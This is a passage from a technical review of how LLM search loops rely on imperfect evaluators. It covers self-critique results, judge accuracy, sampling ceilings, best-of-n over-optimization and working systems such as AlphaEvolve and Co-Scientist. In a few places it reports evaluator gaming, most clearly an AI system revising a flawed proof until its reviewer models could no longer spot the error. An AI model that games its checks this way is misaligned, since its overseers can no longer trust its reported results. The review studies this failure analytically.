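| Same prompt, up to 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

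Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four sets, although the drop on the Game of 24 was only two games. It helped on Blocksworld, but less than a sound verifier did.

Stechly and colleagues traced the losses to GPT-4's verdicts. Its *false-negative rate*, the share of correct solutions that it rejected, was 20.7% on the Game of 24, 95.8% on graph coloring, 15.5% on Blocksworld and 97.1% on Mystery Blocksworld. In graph coloring, the program discarded nearly every correct answer and continued to later, worse ones. GPT-4's verdicts there were right 72.4% of the time, but 382 of the 500 test solutions were wrong, so rejecting everything would have been right 76.4% of the time.

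False approvals matter too, especially when correct answers are rare. GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of wrong solutions on the Game of 24. If 5 of 100 first answers are correct, at those rates it accepts about 4 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so most of its approvals are wrong.

Yet GPT-4 was also the judge in tree of thoughts, which solved 74% of the same games. A model can be good enough to guide a search but too unreliable to decide when the search is finished. Tree of thoughts used GPT-4's scores only to rank partial positions and kept five at a time, whereas in the self-critique loop one wrong approval ended the search.

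### The case for sound verifiers

Algorithms can often check a solution more easily than they can find one, and optimism about self-critique often rests on this difference. For example, a program can check a graph coloring by going through the connections once, but no known method finds colorings quickly for all large graphs. Stechly and colleagues argue that this difference has little bearing on a language model, which may be recalling patterns from its training text instead of running a checking procedure. If so, a problem that is easy for a program to check may not be easy for the model.

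If a verifier is sound and also accepts every correct solution, the loop keeps any correct first answer, so it does at least as well as asking once. GPT-4 was nearly sound on Mystery Blocksworld, accepting only 2 of 397 wrong plans, but it was useless as a verifier because it also rejected almost all the correct ones.

Stechly and colleagues also argue that the content of the criticism matters much less than people assume, because repeating the original prompt until the verifier accepted an answer kept most of the gain. On graph coloring, repeating the prompt did slightly better than detailed feedback. On Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. Stechly and colleagues still recommend using the language model mainly to generate ideas and letting outside checkers decide. Where no single checker covers everything,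 they propose several partial ones that must all accept an answer.

The main limitation is that most tasks have no sound verifier. The argument is most useful where code can check a solution but can't easily propose one, as with formal mathematical proofs. Software is only partly like this because tests are often incomplete. For an essay or a business plan, a scaffold has to rely on people or an LLM judge.

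### Judges from 2025 and 2026

An obvious reply to both studies is that their judges date from 2023 and 2024. On questions with a correct answer, judges have improved a great deal since then. These are some of the pairwise accuracies that Norman and colleagues measured on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench:

| Judge | Released | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% |
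| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% |

Only the last three of the 21 judges exceeded 90%, but Norman and colleagues had switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models may be able to score higher. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that language models are not accurate enough to guide a tree search is therefore out of date, at least for the best judges on this kind of question. Their finding that tree search needs a very accurate evaluator came from the simulated oracle, so it doesn't depend on the age of the judges.

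There is much less evidence of progress where quality is a matter of opinion. Mikhailov and colleagues asked models to compare two answers on criteria such as relevance and naturalness, and to pick the better one or call a tie. GPT-5 matched the human verdict 65.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.8%. Always giving the most common verdict for each criterion and language would have scored 66.0%. Only one person labeled each pair, though, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between people.

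Reasoning before the verdict seems to reduce some biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared judges with and without a reasoning step and concluded that reasoning makes them less sensitive to order and length. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), a long chain of thought made judges less likely to favor their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of such an effect, but they tested ordinary models asked to think step by step, not models trained to reason.

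The closest test of self-critique with reasoning models comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They studied 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, on nine sets of problems. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then labeled a solution correct or incorrect. The researchers estimated how much accuracy would rise if a program kept sampling solutions until the verifier accepted one. If the solver is right with probability $a$, and the verifier accepts a share $T$ of correct solutions and a share $F$ of wrong ones, the gain is

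$$\frac{aT}{aT+(1-a)F}-a.$$

With $a=0.6$, $T=0.9$ and $F=0.3$, accuracy rises from 60% to about 82%. If the verifier instead accepts 80% of wrong solutions, accuracy rises only to about 63%.

For Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when it checked solutions from a different family. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or closely related models. These results partly support Stechly and colleagues' warning. An extra round of self-checking mostly added little in these tests, a milder result than the collapse they saw with GPT-4, and a checker from another family was more useful. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Norman and colleagues tested their judges in a tree search, where the evaluator must also rate unfinished solutions.

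Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a second check because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models' outputs, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If they are right, reasoning models already do some of the evaluator's work in their chain of thought. However, counting phrases doesn't show whether the checks catch errors.

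## Theory and scaling: more search with an imperfect evaluator

Drawing more samples can make up for a weak proposer, because each attempt raises the chance that at least one sample is correct, but it doesn't make the evaluator more accurate. An evaluator that approves one wrong answer in ten will keep doing so however many samples are drawn, and this limits what a longer search can achieve.

### The ceiling on sampling until acceptance

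Lu and colleagues' formula for the gain from checking assumes that a program keeps sampling until the evaluator accepts an answer. A real program has a limited number of attempts, $N$. Let $p$ be the chance that a sample is correct, and let $T$ and $F$ again be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. The chance that it accepts a given sample is

$$s=pT+(1-p)F.$$

The program returns a correct answer on attempt $k$ if the evaluator rejects the first $k-1$ samples and then accepts a correct one, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}pT$. Adding this up over $N$ attempts gives the success rate

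$$S_N=\frac{pT}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right].$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one answer within $N$ attempts, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction in front, which also appears in Lu and colleagues' formula, is the share of accepted answers that are correct. This share doesn't depend on $N$, so drawing more samples can't raise the success rate above it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a program that draws all $N$ samples first and then picks one of the accepted answers at random.

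For example, suppose 10% of samples are correct, and the evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of what it accepts is correct. With 10 samples, coverage (the chance that at least one sample is correct) is 65%, and success (the chance that the search returns a correct answer) is 43%. With 50 samples, coverage reaches 99.5%, but success rises only to 50%.

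The ceiling rises quickly as the evaluator accepts fewer wrong answers:

| Wrong answers accepted | Ceiling | Success with 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5% | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| 1% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| None (sound verifier) | 100% | 99.1% |

The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{T}{F},$$

so halving $F$ doubles them. Accepting every correct answer instead of 90% would raise the 50% ceiling only to 52.6%, because a wrongly rejected answer usually costs just another sample. The formula also shows why hard problems suffer most. If only 1% of samples are correct, the same evaluator has a ceiling of 8.3%.

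When an evaluator gives scores, a stricter threshold for accepting answers rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones. The right threshold depends on the number of samples. Iyengar tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with a language model judging an agent's proposed fixes. With only one attempt per issue, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the evaluator rejected some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to use instead. The best plan used no evaluator for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

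Another possible remedy is to run the evaluator several times and take a majority vote. If its errors were independent, three calls would cut false acceptances in the example from 10% to 2.8% and raise the ceiling from 50% to 79%. In practice, the evaluator tends to accept the same wrong answers again. Iyengar compared eight LLM judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking nine verdicts instead of one, each from a randomly chosen judge, multiplied acceptances of correct answers by 1.026 and acceptances of wrong ones by 1.052. The average ceiling stayed at about 72%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the extra calls did reduce false acceptances, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%.

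### When another attempt does harm

In the formula, success never falls as $N$ grows. But the formula treats returning a wrong answer as no worse than returning nothing, which is seldom true of software, where a hidden bug can do more harm than a missing feature.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined the effect of accepting wrong programs on HumanEval. They used the benchmark's original tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost points, and returning nothing scored zero. Even when the score ignored the computation used, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

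A small example shows why there can be a best number of attempts. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 50% of samples correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The evaluator is the same as before, and a correct answer earns one point while a wrong one loses one. An accepted answer is then worth 0.8 points on average on an easy problem and −0.83 on a hard one. The evaluator accepts an answer to most easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where most accepted answers are wrong. In this example, it is best to stop after three attempts if none has been accepted.

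Stroebl and colleagues also showed that a weak model can't always match a strong one by sampling many answers. If the weak model's answers that pass the tests are correct less often than the strong model's single answers, the weak model can't catch up however many answers it samples. This was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Iyengar instead measured the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true, because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs but its mistakes are harder to detect. The false-acceptance rate therefore depends on both the proposer and the tests, so a designer who upgrades the proposer needs to measure it again.

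### Best-of-n and over-optimization

With best-of-n, success can actually decline as the number of samples grows, even if wrong answers cost nothing extra.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the evaluator ranks them above almost all wrong ones. One answer in a thousand, however, contains a flaw that earns a higher score than any correct answer. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if no sample has the flaw and at least one is correct, which has probability

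$$0.999^n-0.699^n.$$

| Samples | Chance that the returned answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 16 | 98% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

The score of the returned answer keeps rising as the search continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, can keep improving while true quality falls. When this happens, the program has over-optimized the score, which is a *proxy* for quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

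Theorists measure how far selection moves the output away from the model's usual behavior with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely each returned answer has become. Let $x$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single sample, $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples has density $nx^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

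$$\int_0^1 nx^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nx^{n-1}\right)dx=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If answers can tie, the true divergence may be smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. It gives 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Although this average grows slowly, the highest-scoring answers become up to $n$ times more likely, because the density at $x=1$ is $n$. In the example, best-of-1,000 raises the chance of returning the flawed answer from 0.1% to 63%.

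Khalaf and colleagues argue that as the number of samples grows, quality under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once. If it rises and then falls, they call the peak the *hacking threshold*. They claim this for any bounded measure of quality, but it does not hold for all of them. For example, if the correct answers are exactly those with $x$ between 0.7 and 0.9 or between 0.99 and 0.999, success rises to 47% at five samples, falls to 27% at 27 and climbs back to 68% at 200. It is still reasonable to expect a single peak when only the very highest scores are misleading.

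They propose *soft best-of-n*, which picks an answer at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, rather than always returning the top-scoring one. Here $r$ is the answer's score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly scores count. HedgeTune, their procedure for choosing settings such as $\lambda$, needs a set of answers whose true quality is known.

### A selection rule that limits its trust

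Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed how far best-of-n falls short of a good reference policy. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the evaluator's typical error (root mean squared error) on the model's answers, and $C$ is larger when the model rarely produces the answers that the reference policy favors. More samples shrink the left-hand term by making a good answer more likely to appear, but they enlarge the right-hand term by also bringing in rare answers that the evaluator badly overrates. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss grows this way, though it need not on every task.

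Balancing the two terms gives a best $N$ roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, so cutting the evaluator's error to a tenth raises the best $N$ by a factor of only about 4.6. Even with the best $N$, the worst-case shortfall is on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the theoretical limit for any method is on the order of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, then ignoring constants, the shortfall is 0.01 and the limit is 0.001.

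Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to multiply the model's own probability for each answer by the weight

$$w=\max\!\left(0,\frac{\hat r-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the answer's score, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and the program chooses $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. If four samples score 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 and $\beta=0.2$, then $\lambda=0.4$ and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. An answer that scores 1.0 becomes three times as likely as before, one that scores 0.6 keeps its probability, and the program never returns the other two. It then draws a fresh batch and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight.

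The largest possible weight depends on $\beta$ and the scores, not on the number of samples. With a maximum weight of 3, the program in the earlier example would return the flawed answer at most 0.3% of the time, whatever the budget. The same limit would keep correct answers below 90%, while best-of-n reached 98% at its peak, so a designer who already knows the best number of samples would get more correct answers with best-of-n.

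On GSM8K, with the open reward model OASST as the evaluator, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as $N$ grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not decline. InferenceTimePessimism still needs a good value of $\beta$, which depends on how wrong the evaluator is, and it can't recover information that the evaluator lacks.

### When the selection rule is at fault

Tree search can also perform worse with a larger budget, but the evaluator is not always the main cause. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) kept the evaluator fixed and changed how the search allocates its budget.

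They started from the search in AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero guides MCTS with a *value network*, trained to predict how well a position will turn out. It chooses among actions with a rule called PUCT, which takes the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ and $N$ mean the same as in the UCT rule, $c$ sets the weight on exploration, and $P(s,a)$ is the prior probability of the action. Here an action was one line of a solution. Ugadiarov and colleagues took the prior from Llama 2 7B, an older open model, which they had fine-tuned on each task. The value network was a copy of the same model with an added output for the score. After each round of simulations, the search sampled the next line, with higher probability for lines the simulations had visited more often.

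ReSCALE uses the same language model and value network as the method it replaces. The larger budgets allow more simulations and a wider, deeper tree. Each accuracy figure for the tree searches is an average over several settings.

| Method | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Game of 24 tokens | Game of 24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style, small budget | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% |
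| AlphaZero-style, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% |
| AlphaZero-style, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE, small | 500–2,000 | 55.1% | 200–2,000 | 71.6% |
| ReSCALE, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 57.9% | 2,000–4,000 | 83.4% |
| ReSCALE, large | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% |
| Best-of-32 | 3,500 | 53.4% | 2,500 | 54.1% |

The AlphaZero-style search scored about three points lower on GSM8K with the large budget than with the medium one. On the Game of 24 it scored only 1.4 points lower, which is close to the variation between settings. Ugadiarov and colleagues inspected the trees behind wrong answers and found that the search had used most of its simulations on a few lines and barely examined the others. A line that looks good early gets more visits, and the final choice favors lines with more visits, so an early advantage can reinforce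 itself.

ReSCALE breaks this pattern with *Sequential Halving*. It fixes the total number of simulations in advance, divides them into rounds, gives each remaining candidate an equal share and drops the worse half after each round. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation in the first round. The best four then get two each, and the last two get four each. Both finalists have had seven simulations, so neither can win just because the search visited it more often.

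*Gumbel sampling* chooses which candidates enter this contest. For each candidate with probability $p_i$, the program draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, computes

$$\ln p_i-\ln(-\ln u_i),$$

and keeps the candidates with the highest totals. The added noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property: candidate $i$ comes out on top with probability exactly $p_i$, and the top $M$ are a random sample without repeats. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and there is room for two. Independent draws would pick the same candidate twice 46% of the time. Always taking the two most likely would exclude the third for good. Gumbel sampling never repeats a candidate and includes the third about 29% of the time.

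After the simulations, ReSCALE multiplies each candidate's estimated value by 50 plus the highest visit count, and adds the result to the candidate's total. A 0.1 advantage in value therefore adds at least 5, while a candidate with probability 0.6 gains only 1.8 over one with probability 0.1. The value network's estimates still largely determine which candidates survive, so a consistently wrong evaluator would lead to bad choices in ReSCALE too.

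In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Restoring PUCT in place of Sequential Halving at the root lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. The evaluator stayed the same, so much of the earlier decline must come from how the search divided its simulations. However, going from the medium to the large budget more than doubled the number of tokens and raised ReSCALE's GSM8K score by only half a point, which could be noise.

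PUCT sometimes improves with a larger search budget. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and a jointly trained value predictor in *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 30% with one simulation to about 56% with 128. Their search also removes near-duplicate branches, which may prevent some of the crowding. But the procedure they describe rewards finished answers using a rule-based correctness check, and the paper doesn't make clear whether they switched this off during testing. If they left it on, the search relied on a check that an ordinary user could not provide.

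### Comparisons at equal cost

Best-of-32 in the table used the same value network as the tree searches. On the Game of 24, it solved 54.1% of puzzles with about 2,500 tokens, while both tree searches solved over 83% with 2,000 to 4,000. On GSM8K, the AlphaZero-style search scored 2.6 points higher than best-of-32 with fewer tokens. The larger gap on the Game of 24 fits the earlier tree-of-thoughts results, where bad first steps ruined most complete attempts.

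Ugadiarov and colleagues did not include majority voting, which had matched RAP on GSM8K with far fewer calls in Lee and colleagues' tests. Neither study compares all three methods with the same number of tokens, so the evidence for tree search is strong on the Game of 24 but weak on ordinary maths problems.

Majority voting also fails when the correct answer is rare among the samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem and found many such cases. Using samples from that study, Iyengar reports that majority voting with Llama 3 8B levels off at about 43% accuracy on competition maths problems, although 98% of the problems have at least one correct sample. A good evaluator could recover some of those rare answers.

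*Weighted voting* combines the two approaches by adding up the evaluator's scores for all samples that share a final answer. Suppose three samples answer 12 with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and one answers 15 with a score of 0.9. Best-of-n returns 15, but weighted voting returns 12, because a single overrated sample is less likely to decide the result. On the 2024 AIME, *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) found that weighted voting beat both majority voting and best-of-n once there were at least eight samples. But each method got the same number of samples, so majority voting used less compute because it doesn't run an evaluator.

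Counting samples or tree nodes can hide most of the cost. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the proposer's and evaluator's computing separately, with the approximation

$$C\approx 2P_{\text{prop}}L_{\text{prop}}+2P_{\text{eval}}L_{\text{eval}}+C_{\text{check}},$$

where $P$ is a model's number of parameters, $L$ is the number of tokens it processes, and $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of outside checks such as running tests. If a 7-billion-parameter proposer writes 1,000 tokens and a 70-billion-parameter judge processes another 1,000, the judge does ten times as much work. A count of samples would record one unit either way. Even a count of generated tokens misses the prompts that a scaffold sends again with each call, which made tree of thoughts more expensive than its output suggested.

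Elapsed time depends on how much of the computation can run in parallel. A program can draw 32 complete answers in parallel, but a tree search has to score one step before selecting where to continue. Wei and colleagues therefore list time separately from computation.

A *discriminative verifier* gives an answer a single score, while a *generative verifier* writes out its checks first. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compared the two at equal compute and found discriminative verification more efficient at realistic budgets. A scaffold can use the saved compute to generate more samples.

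Iyengar tested how to divide a fixed budget between generating answers and judging them when each judge call uses as much of the budget as generating an answer. With nine judge calls per answer, success was 1.7 points below the best division on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. With one call per answer, it was close to the best on MATH-500 but 2.6 points below it on GPQA. Iyengar's method measures the proposer and evaluator on a small set of labeled problems and uses the results to choose a division. It came within about 0.1 points of the best on both benchmarks.

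How samples are priced can also change which method performs best. On a set of programming-contest problems, always using the strongest model was best when the price per token was flat or grew with the square root of model size, but lost 0.9 points when the price grew faster than that. On maths problems, the budget was four units, each the price of one sample from an 8-billion-parameter model. One sample from the 70-billion-parameter model was priced at about eight units, which exceeded the budget. Three samples from the smaller model, with a simulated evaluator to choose among them, solved 36% of the problems.

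## Working systems: where an outer loop is still used

If false approvals limit what a longer search can achieve, an outer loop should be most useful where a program can check the results. Four systems from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves computer programs, Google's Co-Scientist proposes scientific hypotheses, and Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician works on research mathematics. Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a solver for the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. AlphaEvolve uses a program to make the final decision on each candidate. The other three use a language model, although people may then check the results.

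| System | Proposer | Prediction of results | Evaluator | Selection rule | Final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models that rewrite earlier programs | None needed, since code runs each program | Scoring code, usually from the user | Evolutionary algorithm | Program |
| Co-Scientist | Gemini agents that write and combine hypotheses | A model steps through the mechanism or experiment | Model reviews and debates | Tournament | Model |
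| AI co-mathematician | Gemini agents that write proofs and code | Code runs calculations; none for proofs | Reviewer models, plus tests for code | Every reviewer must approve | Model |
| Land's solver | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Some candidate programs run on the examples | Three GPT-5.2 judges | Code adds up the judges' points | Model |

### Programs scored by running them

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve in a white paper of the same name. A user gives the system a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator that scores any program. Language models rewrite some of the better programs found so far, code runs and scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection. Every candidate is a complete program, so the evaluator never has to rate a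 partial solution. Wei and colleagues call this type of search *terminal-state* because each step rewrites a whole solution instead of extending an unfinished one.

AlphaEvolve returns only top-ranked correct programs to its database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). If it kept programs by score alone, near-copies of one program could soon crowd out the rest. It therefore uses techniques such as *islands*, populations that evolve separately, and *MAP-Elites*, which keeps the best program of each type, for example of each length.

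In its best-known result, *AlphaEvolve* reports an algorithm that multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. The system also improved the best known algorithms for 14 matrix-multiplication problems. A program can check such an algorithm exactly, so the verifier is sound and a failed attempt wastes only computation.

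The developers also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. According to *AlphaEvolve*, a summary by the software company Composio, the two test problems were matrix multiplication and the *kissing number* (how many equal spheres can touch another one at once). Without evolution, the model started from the same initial program every time, and the results were worse. Both versions used the same evaluator, so this is effectively a comparison with best-of-n, and it suggests that building on earlier successes helps.

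The details of the loop also seem to matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind. With matched settings and budgets, the system beat two other open-source systems on 6 of 9 problems. It also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, though without matched budgets.

A program selects which candidates to keep, using measures that people have to choose. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If they leave out a constraint, the search can find a candidate that scores well but is useless.

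Companies still pay for this kind of loop. AlphaEvolve became generally available on Google Cloud in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

### Hypotheses and proofs judged by models

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 with different prompts. Co-Scientist relies on model judgments because no program can run a medical hypothesis and return a score. One agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, and another reviews them. In one type of review, the model acts as a world model, stepping through the proposed mechanism or experiment to find where it might fail. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the model has learned enough about science to predict what would happen.

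A further agent runs a tournament, in which the model compares two hypotheses, through a simulated debate if they rank highly, and names a winner. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200. In the standard Elo system, which comes from chess, the expected chance that A beats B is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time, and an unexpected result changes the ratings more than an expected one. The system then writes new hypotheses based on the leaders but leaves the originals in the tournament. A bad revision therefore can't replace a good idea, as happened with iterative correction in Chen and colleagues' tests.

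Elo ratings rose with more computation across 203 research goals. But Elo measures how often this judge picks a hypothesis over others, so ratings would also rise if the system got better at producing what the judge picks without producing better hypotheses. Human experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 goals and put Co-Scientist first, with an average rank of 2.36. If the experts had no preference, each system would have averaged 2.5, so the lead was small.

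Gottweis and colleagues tested several agents separately. Web search made the biggest difference to judging novelty. The reviewer gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Refining hypotheses raised precision on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 70.9% to 75.4%. Even with search, the reviewer was still poor at telling right GPQA answers from wrong ones. Its AUC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, was 0.651, while guessing would give 0.5.

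The laboratory results are more persuasive than the ratings. Cancer specialists picked five drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30 suggestions for acute myeloid leukemia, and three of the five inhibited leukemia cells. Experts also picked three from a later list of drugs with no earlier evidence for this disease, and one of them, KIRA6, was clearly active. It halved the growth of one leukemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while the same effect took 180 nanomolar in non-leukemic control cells. But it took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar in two other leukemia lines, so the drug was less toxic to those lines than to the controls.

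These experiments show that Co-Scientist and the experts together can find active drugs. To show that the tournament helped, the laboratory would also have to test drugs the tournament ranked low, or drugs the experts chose without it.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a stricter rule for accepting work. A coordinator divides a project into parallel lines of work, each of which must produce a report. A report counts as finished only when several reviewer models all approve it. For code, the tests must also pass.

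Zheng and colleagues saw this rule fail in two ways. In the first, which they call relatively rare, the system over-optimized against an imperfect evaluator by revising a flawed proof until the reviewers could no longer find the error. In the second, the reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each round.

Discarding a rejected candidate can also be a mistake. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem in group theory, and a reviewer correctly found a gap in its proof. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy was very clever and saw how to fill the gap. A search that deletes failed candidates, as tree of thoughts does, would have discarded the proof.

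On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the system solved 23 of 48, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is mainly based on. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel lines of work, the review cycles and the tools, but they did not test the system with each one removed. The system had no limit on tokens or model calls and could take up to 48 hours per problem, while Epoch AI's standard test sets a hard token limit. Some of its agents could also call Gemini Deep Think, a more expensive reasoning system. The 29-point gain therefore combines the effects of the loop, the tools, the larger budget and access to Deep Think.

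### Choosing among 29 answers

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) generates up to 29 answers per puzzle. Eight come from reading the grids as text, ten from looking at images and eleven from writing code. If the early answers agree, the system stops after eight.

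Three copies of GPT-5.2 then each read all the answers and the reasoning behind them, and name a first and a second choice. Code gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, then adds up the points for each answer. The program submits the two grids with the most points.

A judge may also combine parts of several answers into a new one. On the 167 test grids of the public set, Land compared ways of choosing from the same answers:

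| Selection method | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 120 |
| Judges, existing answers only | 127 |
| Judges, new combinations allowed | 128 |
| Perfect choice among existing answers | 144 |

For all seven extra grids, the most common answer was wrong. For one of them, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid and 8 on another, and the judges included the only correct candidate in their choice. But the judges closed less than a third of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. They also saw the candidates in the same order every time, so they may have shared a position bias.

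Majority voting alone would have solved 72% of these grids. On ARC Prize's non-public test puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% by itself and Land's full system scored 72.9%. The 72% is only loosely comparable with these scores because it comes from the public puzzles, which Land had used to tune the system, but most of the gain seems to come from generating varied answers and counting votes. The different formats probably helped, since only one of the three approaches produced a correct answer on 15 of the 130 grids for which the system generated all 29 answers.

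Land also tried having the model build on its own earlier hints, but dropped this because the answers became too similar. Building on earlier attempts worked for AlphaEvolve, where it can use an exact score to check whether a revision is an improvement. Land has such a score only for the worked examples, not for the test grid, and many wrong rules fit the worked examples. The evidence against hints is informal. A full run cost about \$2,400, so Land did not compare independent and successive attempts at equal cost, or test whether the judges need to read the reasoning.

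### Whether stronger models replace the loop

Land's system led the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard on 3 February 2026. Within days, a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, and later models have passed 90%. Similarly, Gottweis and colleagues noticed in 2025 that newer reasoning models came close to Co-Scientist's Elo ratings with far less computation.

These comparisons show that a scaffold built on last year's models can quickly lose its lead. Land expected this, and also expected the same method to score higher with better models inside it. The comparisons don't show that stronger models make scaffolds unnecessary. Measuring what the loop still adds would require running the newer model both alone and in the same scaffold, and none of the scores above come from such a comparison.

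The "single model" in such comparisons may also contain a loop. Google has described Deep Think as exploring several ideas in parallel, but has not published how many it explores or how it chooses among them. Costs on the February leaderboard suggest how much computation can hide behind one product name:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | \$1.90 |
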